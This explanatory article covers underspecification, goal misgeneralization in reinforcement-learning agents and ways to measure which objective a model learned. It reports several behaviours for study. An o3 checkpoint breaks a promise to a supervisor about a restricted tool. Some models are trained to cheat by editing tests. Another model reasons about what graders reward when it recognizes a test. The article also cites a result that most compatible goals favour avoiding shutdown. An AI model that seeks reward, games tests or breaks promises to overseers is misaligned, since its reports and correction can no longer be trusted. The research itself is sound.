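# How random seeds and data order change what a model learns to pursue, and how to measure it

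## What a training run leaves undecided

To build a modern machine-learning model, developers choose an architecture, gather data, pick a measure of success and let an algorithm adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) until it scores well. A *training run* is one complete training of a model. Two runs with the same code, data and settings can still produce different models because chance enters at several points. For instance, the weights usually start at random values, and the training examples usually come in a random order. A *random seed* is the number that fixes these chance choices.

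Developers mostly judge a finished model by its *held-out performance*, its score on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. Two runs of the same training recipe tend to produce models with almost the same score, but those models may still behave differently *out of distribution*, on inputs and in situations unlike those in training. For example, two image classifiers may disagree about blurred photographs, or two game-playing agents may head for different places.

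### Underspecification

A training procedure is *underspecified* when it can return many models that have equally good held-out scores but behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe this using two sets in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. F contains all the predictors that a given architecture can express, and F* contains those whose risk (expected error on the training distribution) is close to the lowest attainable. Training minimizes risk and the held-out test estimates it, so together they can establish that a model belongs to F* but can't distinguish it from the other members. If the members rely on different rules, the run returns one of those rules more or less arbitrarily, even when F* contains a model that would behave well everywhere.

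D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with an epidemic model small enough to follow on paper. The model divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R). It has two parameters: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

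dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

where the first term counts new infections and the second counts recoveries. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. That is exponential growth at the rate β − 1/D. A forecaster with nothing but early case counts can estimate this one number, and no amount of care with the counts will separate β from D.

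Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, doubling about every three and a half days. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 days would produce this growth, and so would one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 days. Each pair of values also determines the later peak, which occurs when dI/dt = 0, after S/N has fallen to 1/(βD). The product βD, written R₀, is the number of people one case infects in a wholly susceptible population. Susceptible people become infected at the rate dS/dt = −β(S/N)I. Dividing dI/dt by dS/dt and integrating from the start of the epidemic gives the share of the population infected at the peak, 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀.

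| β | D | Early growth, β − 1/D | R₀ = βD | Infected share at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 3 | 1 − (1 + 1.099)/3 ≈ 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 1.4 | 1 − (1 + 0.336)/1.4 ≈ 4.5% |

Two forecasts match the early data equally well, but in a city of a million, one predicts about 300,000 people infected at once and the other about 45,000.

The pair that a fitting procedure returns depends on where it starts. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the two parameters by gradient descent, which changes them in small steps that reduce the error, and got a wide variety of forecasts by changing only the initial value of D. The distribution from which they drew those initial values also substantially affected the distribution of forecasts. When an experimenter repeats training to see how much the outcomes vary, the spread therefore depends partly on how the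 starting points were drawn, so it is not a neutral measure of what the data leave open. Epidemiologists decide between the pairs using studies of viral dynamics in patients, which bear on D, and data on contact patterns, which bear on β.

### When every run fails, and when only some do

Training data can also favour the wrong rule outright, unlike the epidemic data, which were sound but insufficient. D'Amour and colleagues call the result a structural failure. In their example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought were cancerous, and their judgement may have rested on information that was not in the photograph. A model that uses the ink therefore scores better on held-out photographs than one that looks only at the lesion. In the clinic, the model is meant to inform the doctor's judgement, so it is used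 before any ink is drawn. Any run of this recipe that trains well will depend on the ink, whatever its seed.

If the photographs alone had been enough to identify every cancer, a rule based on ink and a rule based on the lesion would have scored equally well on held-out data. One run might have learned the first rule and another the second. This is failure through underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues found signs of it when they retrained deep networks for vision, language and medicine with small changes such as a new seed.

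The distinction determines what a *seed sweep*, a set of runs of one recipe that differ only in the random seed, can show. If the models score alike on held-out data but differ on some further test, that is evidence that the recipe did not fix the tested behaviour. Agreement is much harder to interpret. The models may agree because the data singled out the right rule, or because the data favoured a wrong one, as with the ink. They may also agree when the data supported several rules equally, because architectures and optimisers have inductive biases, meaning that they tend towards some solutions over others. A strong enough bias will take every run to the same part of F*. Because retraining with new seeds does not explore all of F*, D'Amour and colleagues describe it as a conservative indicator of underspecification.

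### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, the model is an agent that acts in an environment, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The designer chooses the reward with some goal in mind. The agent's *learned objective* is the goal that best describes what its behaviour brings about, and an observer infers it from that behaviour rather than from the weights. The learned objective may differ from the designer's goal, because pursuing it only has to earn reward in the situations that training contained.

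AI safety researchers had discussed this possibility for several years before a team at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, first demonstrated it in a trained agent in 2021. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a platform game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues had built to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin, its only source of reward. In the standard game the coin is always at the far right. The team trained an agent on 100,000 procedurally generated levels for 200 million timesteps, then moved the coin to random, reachable positions. The agent still avoided the monsters and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

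Counting collected coins would have hidden much of this. In *CoinRun*, a replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that the trained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, while a policy that blindly cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. So most of the coins the agent got lay in its path, and its small lead may only reflect skill at staying alive. (The baseline differs from the one in the original experiment, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.) In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion by making the coin invisible, which hardly changed the agent's average reward.

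*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a model competently pursues, out of distribution, a goal that fitted the training data but that the designer did not intend. Koch and colleagues first called this "objective robustness failure" and adopted the newer term in a later version of their paper. Competence distinguishes it from the more familiar failure, in which a model stops doing anything useful. Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent, which learned in training to visit coloured spheres in a certain order by following an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's visual input upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. Its skill at following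 made it score far worse than an agent moving at random, although the reward had been correct throughout.

Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, a condition the CoinRun paper lacks. Without a condition like this, an agent that could not reach the coin would count as having the wrong goal. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well.

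### How many levels does it take to settle the matter?

If the problem is that the coin is always at the end of the level, placing it elsewhere in a few training levels should help. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed at random in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. As the share rose, the agents less often reached the end of the level without the coin. In a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), a LessWrong post by jbkjr and Langosco about the same experiments, adamShimi pointed out that 2% was enough to cut these failures to about a third, but that failures of competence, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, became more frequent. One of adamShimi's guesses was that a few random coins teach an agent that running right is not enough before it has the skill to do better. Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions,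 and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also collected them when they were placed elsewhere in the level.

The 2% figure is not a safe rule of thumb. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that the CoinRun experiments tested no share between 0% and 2%. In three simple grid environments of their own, they varied the share of distinguishing levels, those in which the wrong goal leads to worse results than the right one, from 0.001% to 10%. Under standard training, the wrong goal persisted until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of levels in two environments and about 1% in the third.

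They also prove a theorem that explains why a handful of such levels may not be enough. If the return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the levels are distinguishing, an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops short of the optimum, say within ε of it, so it can produce an agent with the wrong goal if α is no larger than ε. With 2% distinguishing levels, for example, the average loss is at most 0.02. Underspecification can therefore occur without an exact tie between rules, because training may penalize a wrong goal too little to rule it out. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but gives no probability for it, because it does not account for inductive bias.

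### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the *training-compatible goal set* as the reward functions that training does not rule out, meaning those under which the trained agent's action was the best available in every state it visited during training. For CoinRun, they list two types: functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level. Strictly speaking, the set is vast, because a function can assign any reward to states that never occurred in training and still belong to it.

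In a toy example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights by watching Alice choose. It scores each flight as a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it looks for weights that reproduce her choices. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she prefers cheap, direct, daytime flights. The assistant sees her make two choices, and each time she takes the only direct flight, which leaves at night. In the first choice, the direct night flight costs 7 units, and the alternatives are a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Alice's weights score the three at −10, −12 and −13. The weights 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who enjoys paying more and flying at night, score them at 9, 1 and 3. Both sets of weights rank the same flight first, and they also agree on the second choice. The weights 1, 1 and 3, which describe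 someone who likes stops as well, fit both choices too. The two choices rule out many combinations of weights, but they don't determine the sign of any single weight. Between a cheap direct day flight and an expensive direct night flight, Alice's weights favor the first, while both of the other sets favor the second.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies on every distribution used in training. Their general result is that training in such an environment may produce an agent with the wrong goal if the two goals diverge badly elsewhere and the training procedure is indifferent between all agents that are fully capable in training.

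Real training procedures probably favor some compatible goals far more than others. Krakovna and Kramar instead assume that a run draws its goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. With this and other simplifications, they prove that most goals in the set would lead an agent to avoid being shut down in a new situation. They present the uniform draw as an assumption for later work to relax. Shah and colleagues expect inductive biases to make one goal much more likely than its rivals, and CoinRun seems to support them. The invisible-coin result was an average over ten seeds. If the runs had split evenly between seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level, hiding the coin should have lowered the average reward considerably. Koch and colleagues suggest that agents learn to run to the end because "move right" is such a simple pattern of action. The CoinRun data thus leave the goal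 open, yet repeated runs mostly learn the same unintended goal.

### What it means to say that a model has an objective

All these attributions of goals rest on what the models did. Koch and colleagues take their standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which a system is said to have a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour. Meeting this standard does not imply that the weights contain a representation of the goal, let alone that the model desires anything. An agent that acts at random has no goal in this sense, and a mere list of whatever an agent happens to do does not count as one.

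A later version of the same paper tries to make the standard exact, using a method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. The method compares how likely an agent heading for some goal would be to produce a path with how likely a device would be to do so, where a device is a fixed rule that turns the immediate observation into a move. The researchers tested the method on paths they had constructed by hand in a small grid. The calculated probability that an agent had produced the path was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the wrong square and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice the judgement stays informal.

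Any such description also holds only as far as someone has tested it. "Reach the end of the level" and "keep moving right" both fit the CoinRun agent well on ordinary levels, because every level ends in a solid wall. When Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it on all 114 occasions that it got there, which favours "keep moving right". Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. For reasons like this, Shah and colleagues speak only of goals that are consistent with a model's behaviour in a given setting, and they allow that there may be several at once.

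## Building a test that shows which objective was learned

A *stress test* is a test built so that models with equal held-out scores but different learned rules or objectives give different answers. To build one for objectives, a researcher goes through five steps:

1. List the objectives that fit the training data.
2. Build situations in which those objectives recommend different actions.
3. Confirm that the models are equally competent in those situations.
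4. Measure how often a model does each thing by accident.
5. Score the models' preferences.

### Rival objectives and situations that separate them

No list can cover every compatible goal, so researchers look for things that coincided with reward during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the later version of the CoinRun paper, expect a rival goal to be learned when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal or is achieved more often. In their game Keys and Chests, collecting keys is a rival goal of the second kind. An agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses up one key for each chest it opens, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the scarce item and an agent that went after every key would open plenty of chests along the way.

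To test whether the agent had learned to open chests or to collect keys, the team built mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the corner of the screen.

D'Amour and colleagues would call this a *shifted* evaluation, in which the test distribution differs from the training distribution in a chosen way. They describe two other kinds of stress test. A *stratified* evaluation divides the ordinary test data into subgroups, for instance by patients' skin type, and compares the scores. It can separate two objectives only if the held-out data already contain cases where they diverge. A *contrastive* evaluation compares the model's outputs on matched inputs that differ in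 one particular respect, such as two copies of a maze with one key in a different position. Shifted evaluations are good at revealing that something is wrong, but their averages can hide the cause, which contrastive evaluations help to find.

### Competence, accidents and misleading cues

The measure of competence should not depend on which goal the agent pursues. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then tested them in mazes with two other objects, either of which ended the episode. They measured competence by average episode length, which was 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. The average can mislead, since an agent that goes straight to an object in most mazes and gets stuck in the rest could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4. They rarely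 saw this, but it is a reason to look at both the mean and the median.

The test needs a separate baseline for how often an agent reaches an object by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for one object stepped on a second, invisible one about 20% of the time, so they treated an 80% choice rate as a full preference.

Their study began as an attempt to reproduce a result from Langosco and colleagues, whose agent had also learned to reach a yellow line. When that agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went to the gem, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. However, the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that this erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. An agent that can't see the line will go to the gem whatever its goal. This loss of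 competence looks like a change of goal, and episode length would not reveal it because the agent still reaches an object quickly.

After the researchers redrew the objects to be equally visible, the first agent they trained still chose the yellow gem over the red line, as if it preferred colour to shape. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, which suggests the opposite preference. The agents receive the red, green and blue parts of an image as separate grids of numbers. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in the red grid, the green grid or both. The agents that chose the green line had probably learned to look mainly at the green grid, where a red line hardly shows up. Either pair of objects alone would have supported a confident but mistaken conclusion about what the agents valued. The remedy is to repeat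 the test with different versions of whatever feature is supposed not to matter.

### Scoring choices between pairs

With two objects, a percentage is enough to describe a preference. With more, a researcher can offer the agent many different pairs and fit the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each object a score s such that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the agent picks the first object. Elo ratings, used in chess, come from the same kind of model. They change after each contest by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was.

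Suppose an agent picks a key over a chest in 73% of trials, and a chest over a coin in 88%. The odds are 0.73/0.27 ≈ 2.7 and 0.88/0.12 ≈ 7.3, and their logarithms are about 1 and 2. Only differences between scores matter, so the coin can have a score of 0, which puts the chest at 2 and the key at 3. The model then predicts that the agent will pick the key over the coin in 1/(1 + e^−3) ≈ 95% of trials. The researcher can check this prediction against key-coin trials that were left out of the fit. A result near 95% supports a single ranking. If the agent mostly picks the coin, its preferences are circular and no set of scores can describe them.

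Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran this check on maze agents. They divided the pairs of objects into four groups and predicted the choices in each group from scores fitted on the other three. The scores identified the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. This is good evidence of a consistent ranking, but it doesn't show that the predicted percentages were accurate. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025), however, cites a study in which the Bradley-Terry model poorly described matches between about 200 chess programs.

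When Brown and Young model preferences, they also treat "reached neither object" as an option that competes with the objects, so that the model accounts for competence. The ratio of key to chest choices alone would not distinguish an agent that reaches the key in 80 episodes out of 100 and the chest in 20 from one that reaches the key in 8, the chest in 2, and neither in the other 90.

### Is the behaviour goal-directed at all?

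An agent can have consistent preferences without pursuing anything. A reflex such as "turn towards the brightest object" would produce a perfectly good ranking. The "agents and devices" test, which the CoinRun researchers borrowed for their grid paths, addresses this. In the original version, from *Agents and Devices* by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), a device chooses each move from its last move and whatever is directly in front, while an agent mostly takes the best route to some goal but makes occasional errors. For each of these two explanations, the observer calculates the probability of the path, averaged over all the devices or all the goals under consideration. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

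P(agent | path) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where the Ms are the averaged probabilities.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that an experimenter could steer around a grid with four balloons, each a possible goal. The table gives −ln M for six paths, where a lower value means a better explanation.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
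| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 92.14, or 30.30 if agents may switch goals |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path, the difference is 6.85, so the odds in favour of an agent are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1. The inefficient path still counts as an agent's, because that balloon was hard to reach and no simple reflex would have got there. The path with a change of direction looks like a device's or an agent's depending on whether the observer allows agents to change their minds. The random path gets a 92% probability of being a device's, although no rule produced it, because the calculation compares only two explanations and both fit the path poorly.

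Langosco and colleagues use the test to define goal misgeneralization. A policy shows it if the policy earns low reward in the new environment while its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. The same calculation ranks the candidate goals by how well each predicts the path. When the calculation is too large to run, a researcher can ask whether a simple reflex would explain the behaviour as well as the proposed goal does. The two explanations may be equally good. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a thermostat, since "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. "Keep moving right", the best description of the CoinRun agent, seems to be a similar case.

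### Three checks on a spread between runs

Once a test works on single models, researchers can apply it to repeated runs of the same training recipe. D'Amour and colleagues first confirm that the runs have nearly equal held-out scores, then check three properties of the spread in their stress-test results.

The first is its size. If both tests use the same scale, it is most naturally compared with the spread in held-out scores. Otherwise, it can be compared with an outside reference, such as the typical score difference between two model architectures.

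The researchers also check whether held-out scores predict the stress-test results. If they do, some runs may simply have trained better than others, and the models were not really equivalent. They measure this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two tests put the models in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. In one example, they built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants occur together so reliably that one can represent a whole cluster, and each model used a different set of representatives. The models performed about equally well on held-out data from the mostly British training population. Their performance varied far more on people outside that population, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so picking the model with the best held-out score would have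 been little help in finding one that worked elsewhere.

Finally, the differences should be systematic, meaning that they follow a pattern that matters for the application. D'Amour and colleagues often treat a large spread as enough evidence of this, and otherwise examine the outputs. For learned objectives, a sensible check is to give the same models a second test that is built differently. If the runs that favoured keys in one set of mazes also favour them in another, the spread is unlikely to be an accident of the first set.

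### Reward-seeking in language models

In reinforcement learning, a language model's reward often comes from a *grader*, an automated process that scores its outputs. At least two objectives then fit the training data: doing what the developers intended and doing whatever the grader rewards. Step two of the procedure is difficult here because both objectives lead to the same action whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) addresses this by changing what the model believes about the grader. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on those beliefs.

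To change a model's belief, researchers fine-tune it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that present a false claim as fact. The documents describe only what some authority rewards or prefers, and never show an AI model acting on this information, because the fine-tuned model might then just imitate the example.

Teaching one belief at a time did not work. In an early trial, a model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply. Similarly, a model that starts writing what the grader rewards may have inferred that users want it too.

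The team therefore makes two copies of the model and teaches them opposite facts. The first copy learns that the grader G rewards some feature f while another authority D prefers its opposite. The second learns the reverse. If R is the share of outputs that have the feature, then

grader gap = R(G favours f, D favours not-f) − R(G favours not-f, D favours f)

A positive gap means behaviour follows the grader more than the other authority. Because a rate near 0% or 100% can get only slightly closer to that limit, the researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, replacing each R with ln(R/(1 − R)). The features were matters of taste in Python code: which of two ways to build a list, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law.

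To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority. On short Python tasks, every version followed its own authority most. The version trained to please users did worse on other tasks, and leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and training did shift it towards users. That is plausible, but it means that for one of the three models, the method recovered the planted preference only in part.

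They then tested four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The growth was not uniform, and on one set of tasks the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

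Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model needed a restricted tool to finish a task, but to get access to the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
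|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The results need to be compared between copies. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because both contain a lot about honesty. At the late checkpoint, the 87% rate with the documents about completion was close to the original, so those documents did not make the model less honest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty is what changed its behaviour. In a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the gap between copies was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

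The late checkpoint might have had a larger gap only because it was better at recalling the documents. To test this, the researchers kept only the coding-task answers in which the model's written reasoning correctly recalled an authority's preference. The average grader gap still grew. But on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the comparison uses very little data.

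The method also picked out models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for the list-building feature was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

Nearly all of these rates come from a single fine-tuning run per setting. To see how much they might vary, Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, drawing a new sample of documents each time. The share of answers in the tested style ranged from 82% to 88% partway through fine-tuning and from 82% to 86% at the end. Each figure is based on about 200 to 245 answers, which gives a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, so five identical models would typically show a range of about 6 points.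 The repeats therefore showed no variation beyond sampling noise. This was a weak test, though, because any two samples shared 81–84% of their documents and the team was still using an earlier version of its recipe. It also covered only the fine-tuning used for measurement. All the o3 checkpoints come from one reinforcement-learning run, and a run with another seed might have shown a smaller rise or none.

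### When the model recognizes the test

Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources. When they instructed a model to favour one authority, the prompt-based test reliably identified that authority. On the o3 checkpoints, however, the gap did not grow between the early and late checkpoints, and in many comparisons it shrank.

The researchers think that stating the conflict lets the model recognize the test. The late checkpoint reasoned more about how it was being evaluated, which made its final choices hard to interpret. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The test would count this answer as loyalty to users, even though the model was seeking reward. Lost competence may also have contributed, since the late checkpoint was generally worse at following instructions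 in prompts, and this alone would reduce its gap.

One argument against the prompt-based test is that it contradicts the rise the team expected and then found with fine-tuning, but this is slightly circular. Both versions can recover planted preferences, so that check doesn't decide between them. The better reason to trust the fine-tuned version is that its prompts contain no conflict that the model could detect. The team also used automated graders to search about 80,000 answers for signs of suspicion, then read the flagged cases. They found one in which the model wrote that the implanted information might be a red herring. A search like this can find only suspicion that appears in the written answers, and the researchers are unsure whether the method will keep working on more capable models.

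On a new model, a gap near zero would be harder to interpret than a large one, because it could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the new belief never took hold. The team had to adjust its documents and training recipe extensively before the results became reliable, and models that could repeat an implanted fact when asked did not always use it in a task.

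## Choosing what to vary between runs

Most training code takes one seed and derives every random choice from it. Changing that seed shows how much the finished models vary in total, which is what someone judging a training recipe usually wants to know. But to find out where the variation comes from, an experimenter has to give each source of randomness its own seed, then change one and hold the others fixed.

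| Source | How it enters training | What varying it alone shows |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Training starts from random values. In fine-tuning, only newly added weights are random. | Whether the starting point decides the outcome |
| Shuffle of the data | It determines which examples form each batch and when the model sees them. | Whether the order of identical examples matters |
| Dropout and augmentation | Dropout switches off random units at each step. Augmentation crops or flips images at random. | Whether noise during training matters when the start and the data are the same |
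| Sampled actions in reinforcement learning | The agent draws actions at random from its policy, and they determine what it experiences next. | Whether early exploration decides which behaviour it settles on |
| Rounding in hardware | Processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits. | How far runs differ even when every seed is the same |

Repeated fine-tuning runs of a language model usually start from the same pretrained weights, so they don't measure how results vary with the pretraining seed.

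Before any sweep, it is worth running the same seed twice to see how much rounding alone changes the results. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, a study of fine-tuning on mixtures of question types, Siboni and Rostami (2026) trained 30 such duplicates in each of three settings. Mistral-24B reproduced every accuracy exactly. On Qwen3-32B, 111 of 168 accuracies matched and the rest differed by at most 0.79 percentage points. With a second collection of texts and about a tenth as many test questions, the differences reached 3.27 points. In that setting, a three-point gap between two seeds might be due to rounding rather than the seeds.

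The spreads measured from separate sources of randomness can't be treated as shares of a total. In an experiment from *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), researchers changed a single weight in a network's first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows and kept everything else identical. In both an image classifier and a language model, this produced roughly as much variability in performance as any other source of randomness. Any disturbance to the weights seems to set off the full variation. So if changing only the data order gives as wide a spread as changing everything, data order isn't necessarily the main cause.

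### How small differences grow

A change in the last digit of one weight matters only if training amplifies it, which can happen when features compete. A classifier trained with the usual loss adjusts its weights on each example in proportion to its error, 1 − p, where p is the probability it gives to the right answer. Suppose that an object's colour and shape both reveal its label, and that p starts at 0.5. If one run happens to learn colour faster, and colour alone brings p to 0.95, the error falls to 0.05, and shape now gets a tenth of the adjustment it would have got at the start. Researchers call this *gradient starvation*. Another run may learn shape first and then learn little about colour. The two models will score alike unless they are tested on objects whose colour and shape indicate different labels.

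In reinforcement learning the agent's own behaviour supplies its training data, which gives accidents another way to grow. Take an agent with two actions, A and B, that both earn a reward of 1. It picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between its scores for the two actions. The simplest policy-gradient method makes any rewarded action more likely. With learning rate η, d changes by

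+2η(1 − p) after A, and −2ηp after B.

A comes up with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so the expected change is

p · 2η(1 − p) − (1 − p) · 2ηp = 0.

Training favors neither action on average, but each update makes one of them more likely. With η = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, drawing A raises its probability to 62%, while drawing B lowers A's probability to 38%. The second draw is therefore more likely to repeat the first action than to switch.

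| First two actions | Chance | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 31% | 71% |
| A, B | 19% | 47% |
| B, A | 19% | 53% |
| B, B | 31% | 29% |

The two actions match 62% of the time, compared with 50% for two tosses of a fair coin. Once the policy leans toward A, only drawing B can move it back, and it draws B less often the further it leans. An early lean that arises by chance can therefore last a long time.

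Many training recipes for language models subtract the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward, so the model doesn't change if every attempt earns the same. The research group Geodesic analysed what happens when a third, worse action is also available. The expected update to an action's score is then proportional to its probability multiplied by its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose A and B each earn a reward of 1 and C earns 0, and the agent picks A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2, but A's score rises in proportion to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and B's to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A's lead over B therefore grows even on average. In simulations that started with A and B equally likely, some runs came to favour A and others B solely because of which actions were sampled. Larger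 batches and a lower learning rate reduced this effect.

Geodesic also gave the actions unequal rewards: 0.8 for honest attempts at a task and 1 for cheating. If cheating started out rare, the agent learned honest work first, but switched to cheating after enough further training. In this model, an early lead permanently decides the outcome only when the rewards are equal, as they are for two motives that lead to the same behaviour in training. When Geodesic replaced the actions with competing motives, runs with different initial mixtures had identical training curves but behaved differently in new situations. These are toy models, which Geodesic offers as aids to intuition without claiming that language models work this way.

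There is some evidence from a real model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the prevalence of behaviours changes between supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and the end of reinforcement learning. A behaviour that appears in a fraction π of attempts, with mean advantage Ā, gains log-weight

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

per batch, where κη is a constant of the recipe. This is Geodesic's product again. The fine-tuned model was a guide to later behaviour, but prevalence sometimes changed dramatically, and the team predicted the changes better by combining prevalence with advantage. They fitted the constant to one run and compared the predicted gains in reward with those in 318 post-training runs. If such predictions hold up, some of what looks like accident in the later stage is already decided when that stage begins.

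### Experiments that isolate a source

An experimenter can compare two sources of randomness by crossing them, which means training a model for every combination of the two. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, an early language model, in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. Only the 2,048 weights in a new final layer started at random, and the rest of the model's 340 million weights came from pretraining. For each of three language tasks, they combined 25 initializations of that layer with 25 data orders, which took 625 runs. They used a 15-by-15 grid for a fourth task, for a total of 2,100 runs.

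On one task, recognizing paraphrases, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 had a standard deviation of 0.061. The standard deviation averaged 0.058 among runs that shared an initialization and 0.059 among runs that shared a data order. Fixing the initialization therefore removed about 10% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and fixing the order removed about 6%. The rest came from the particular combination of initialization and order, or from other noise, and a grid with one run per cell can't separate the two. Some of the spread also came from runs that never learned the task and did little better than guessing the most common label. A study of goals should exclude such runs, because their failure was one of competence.

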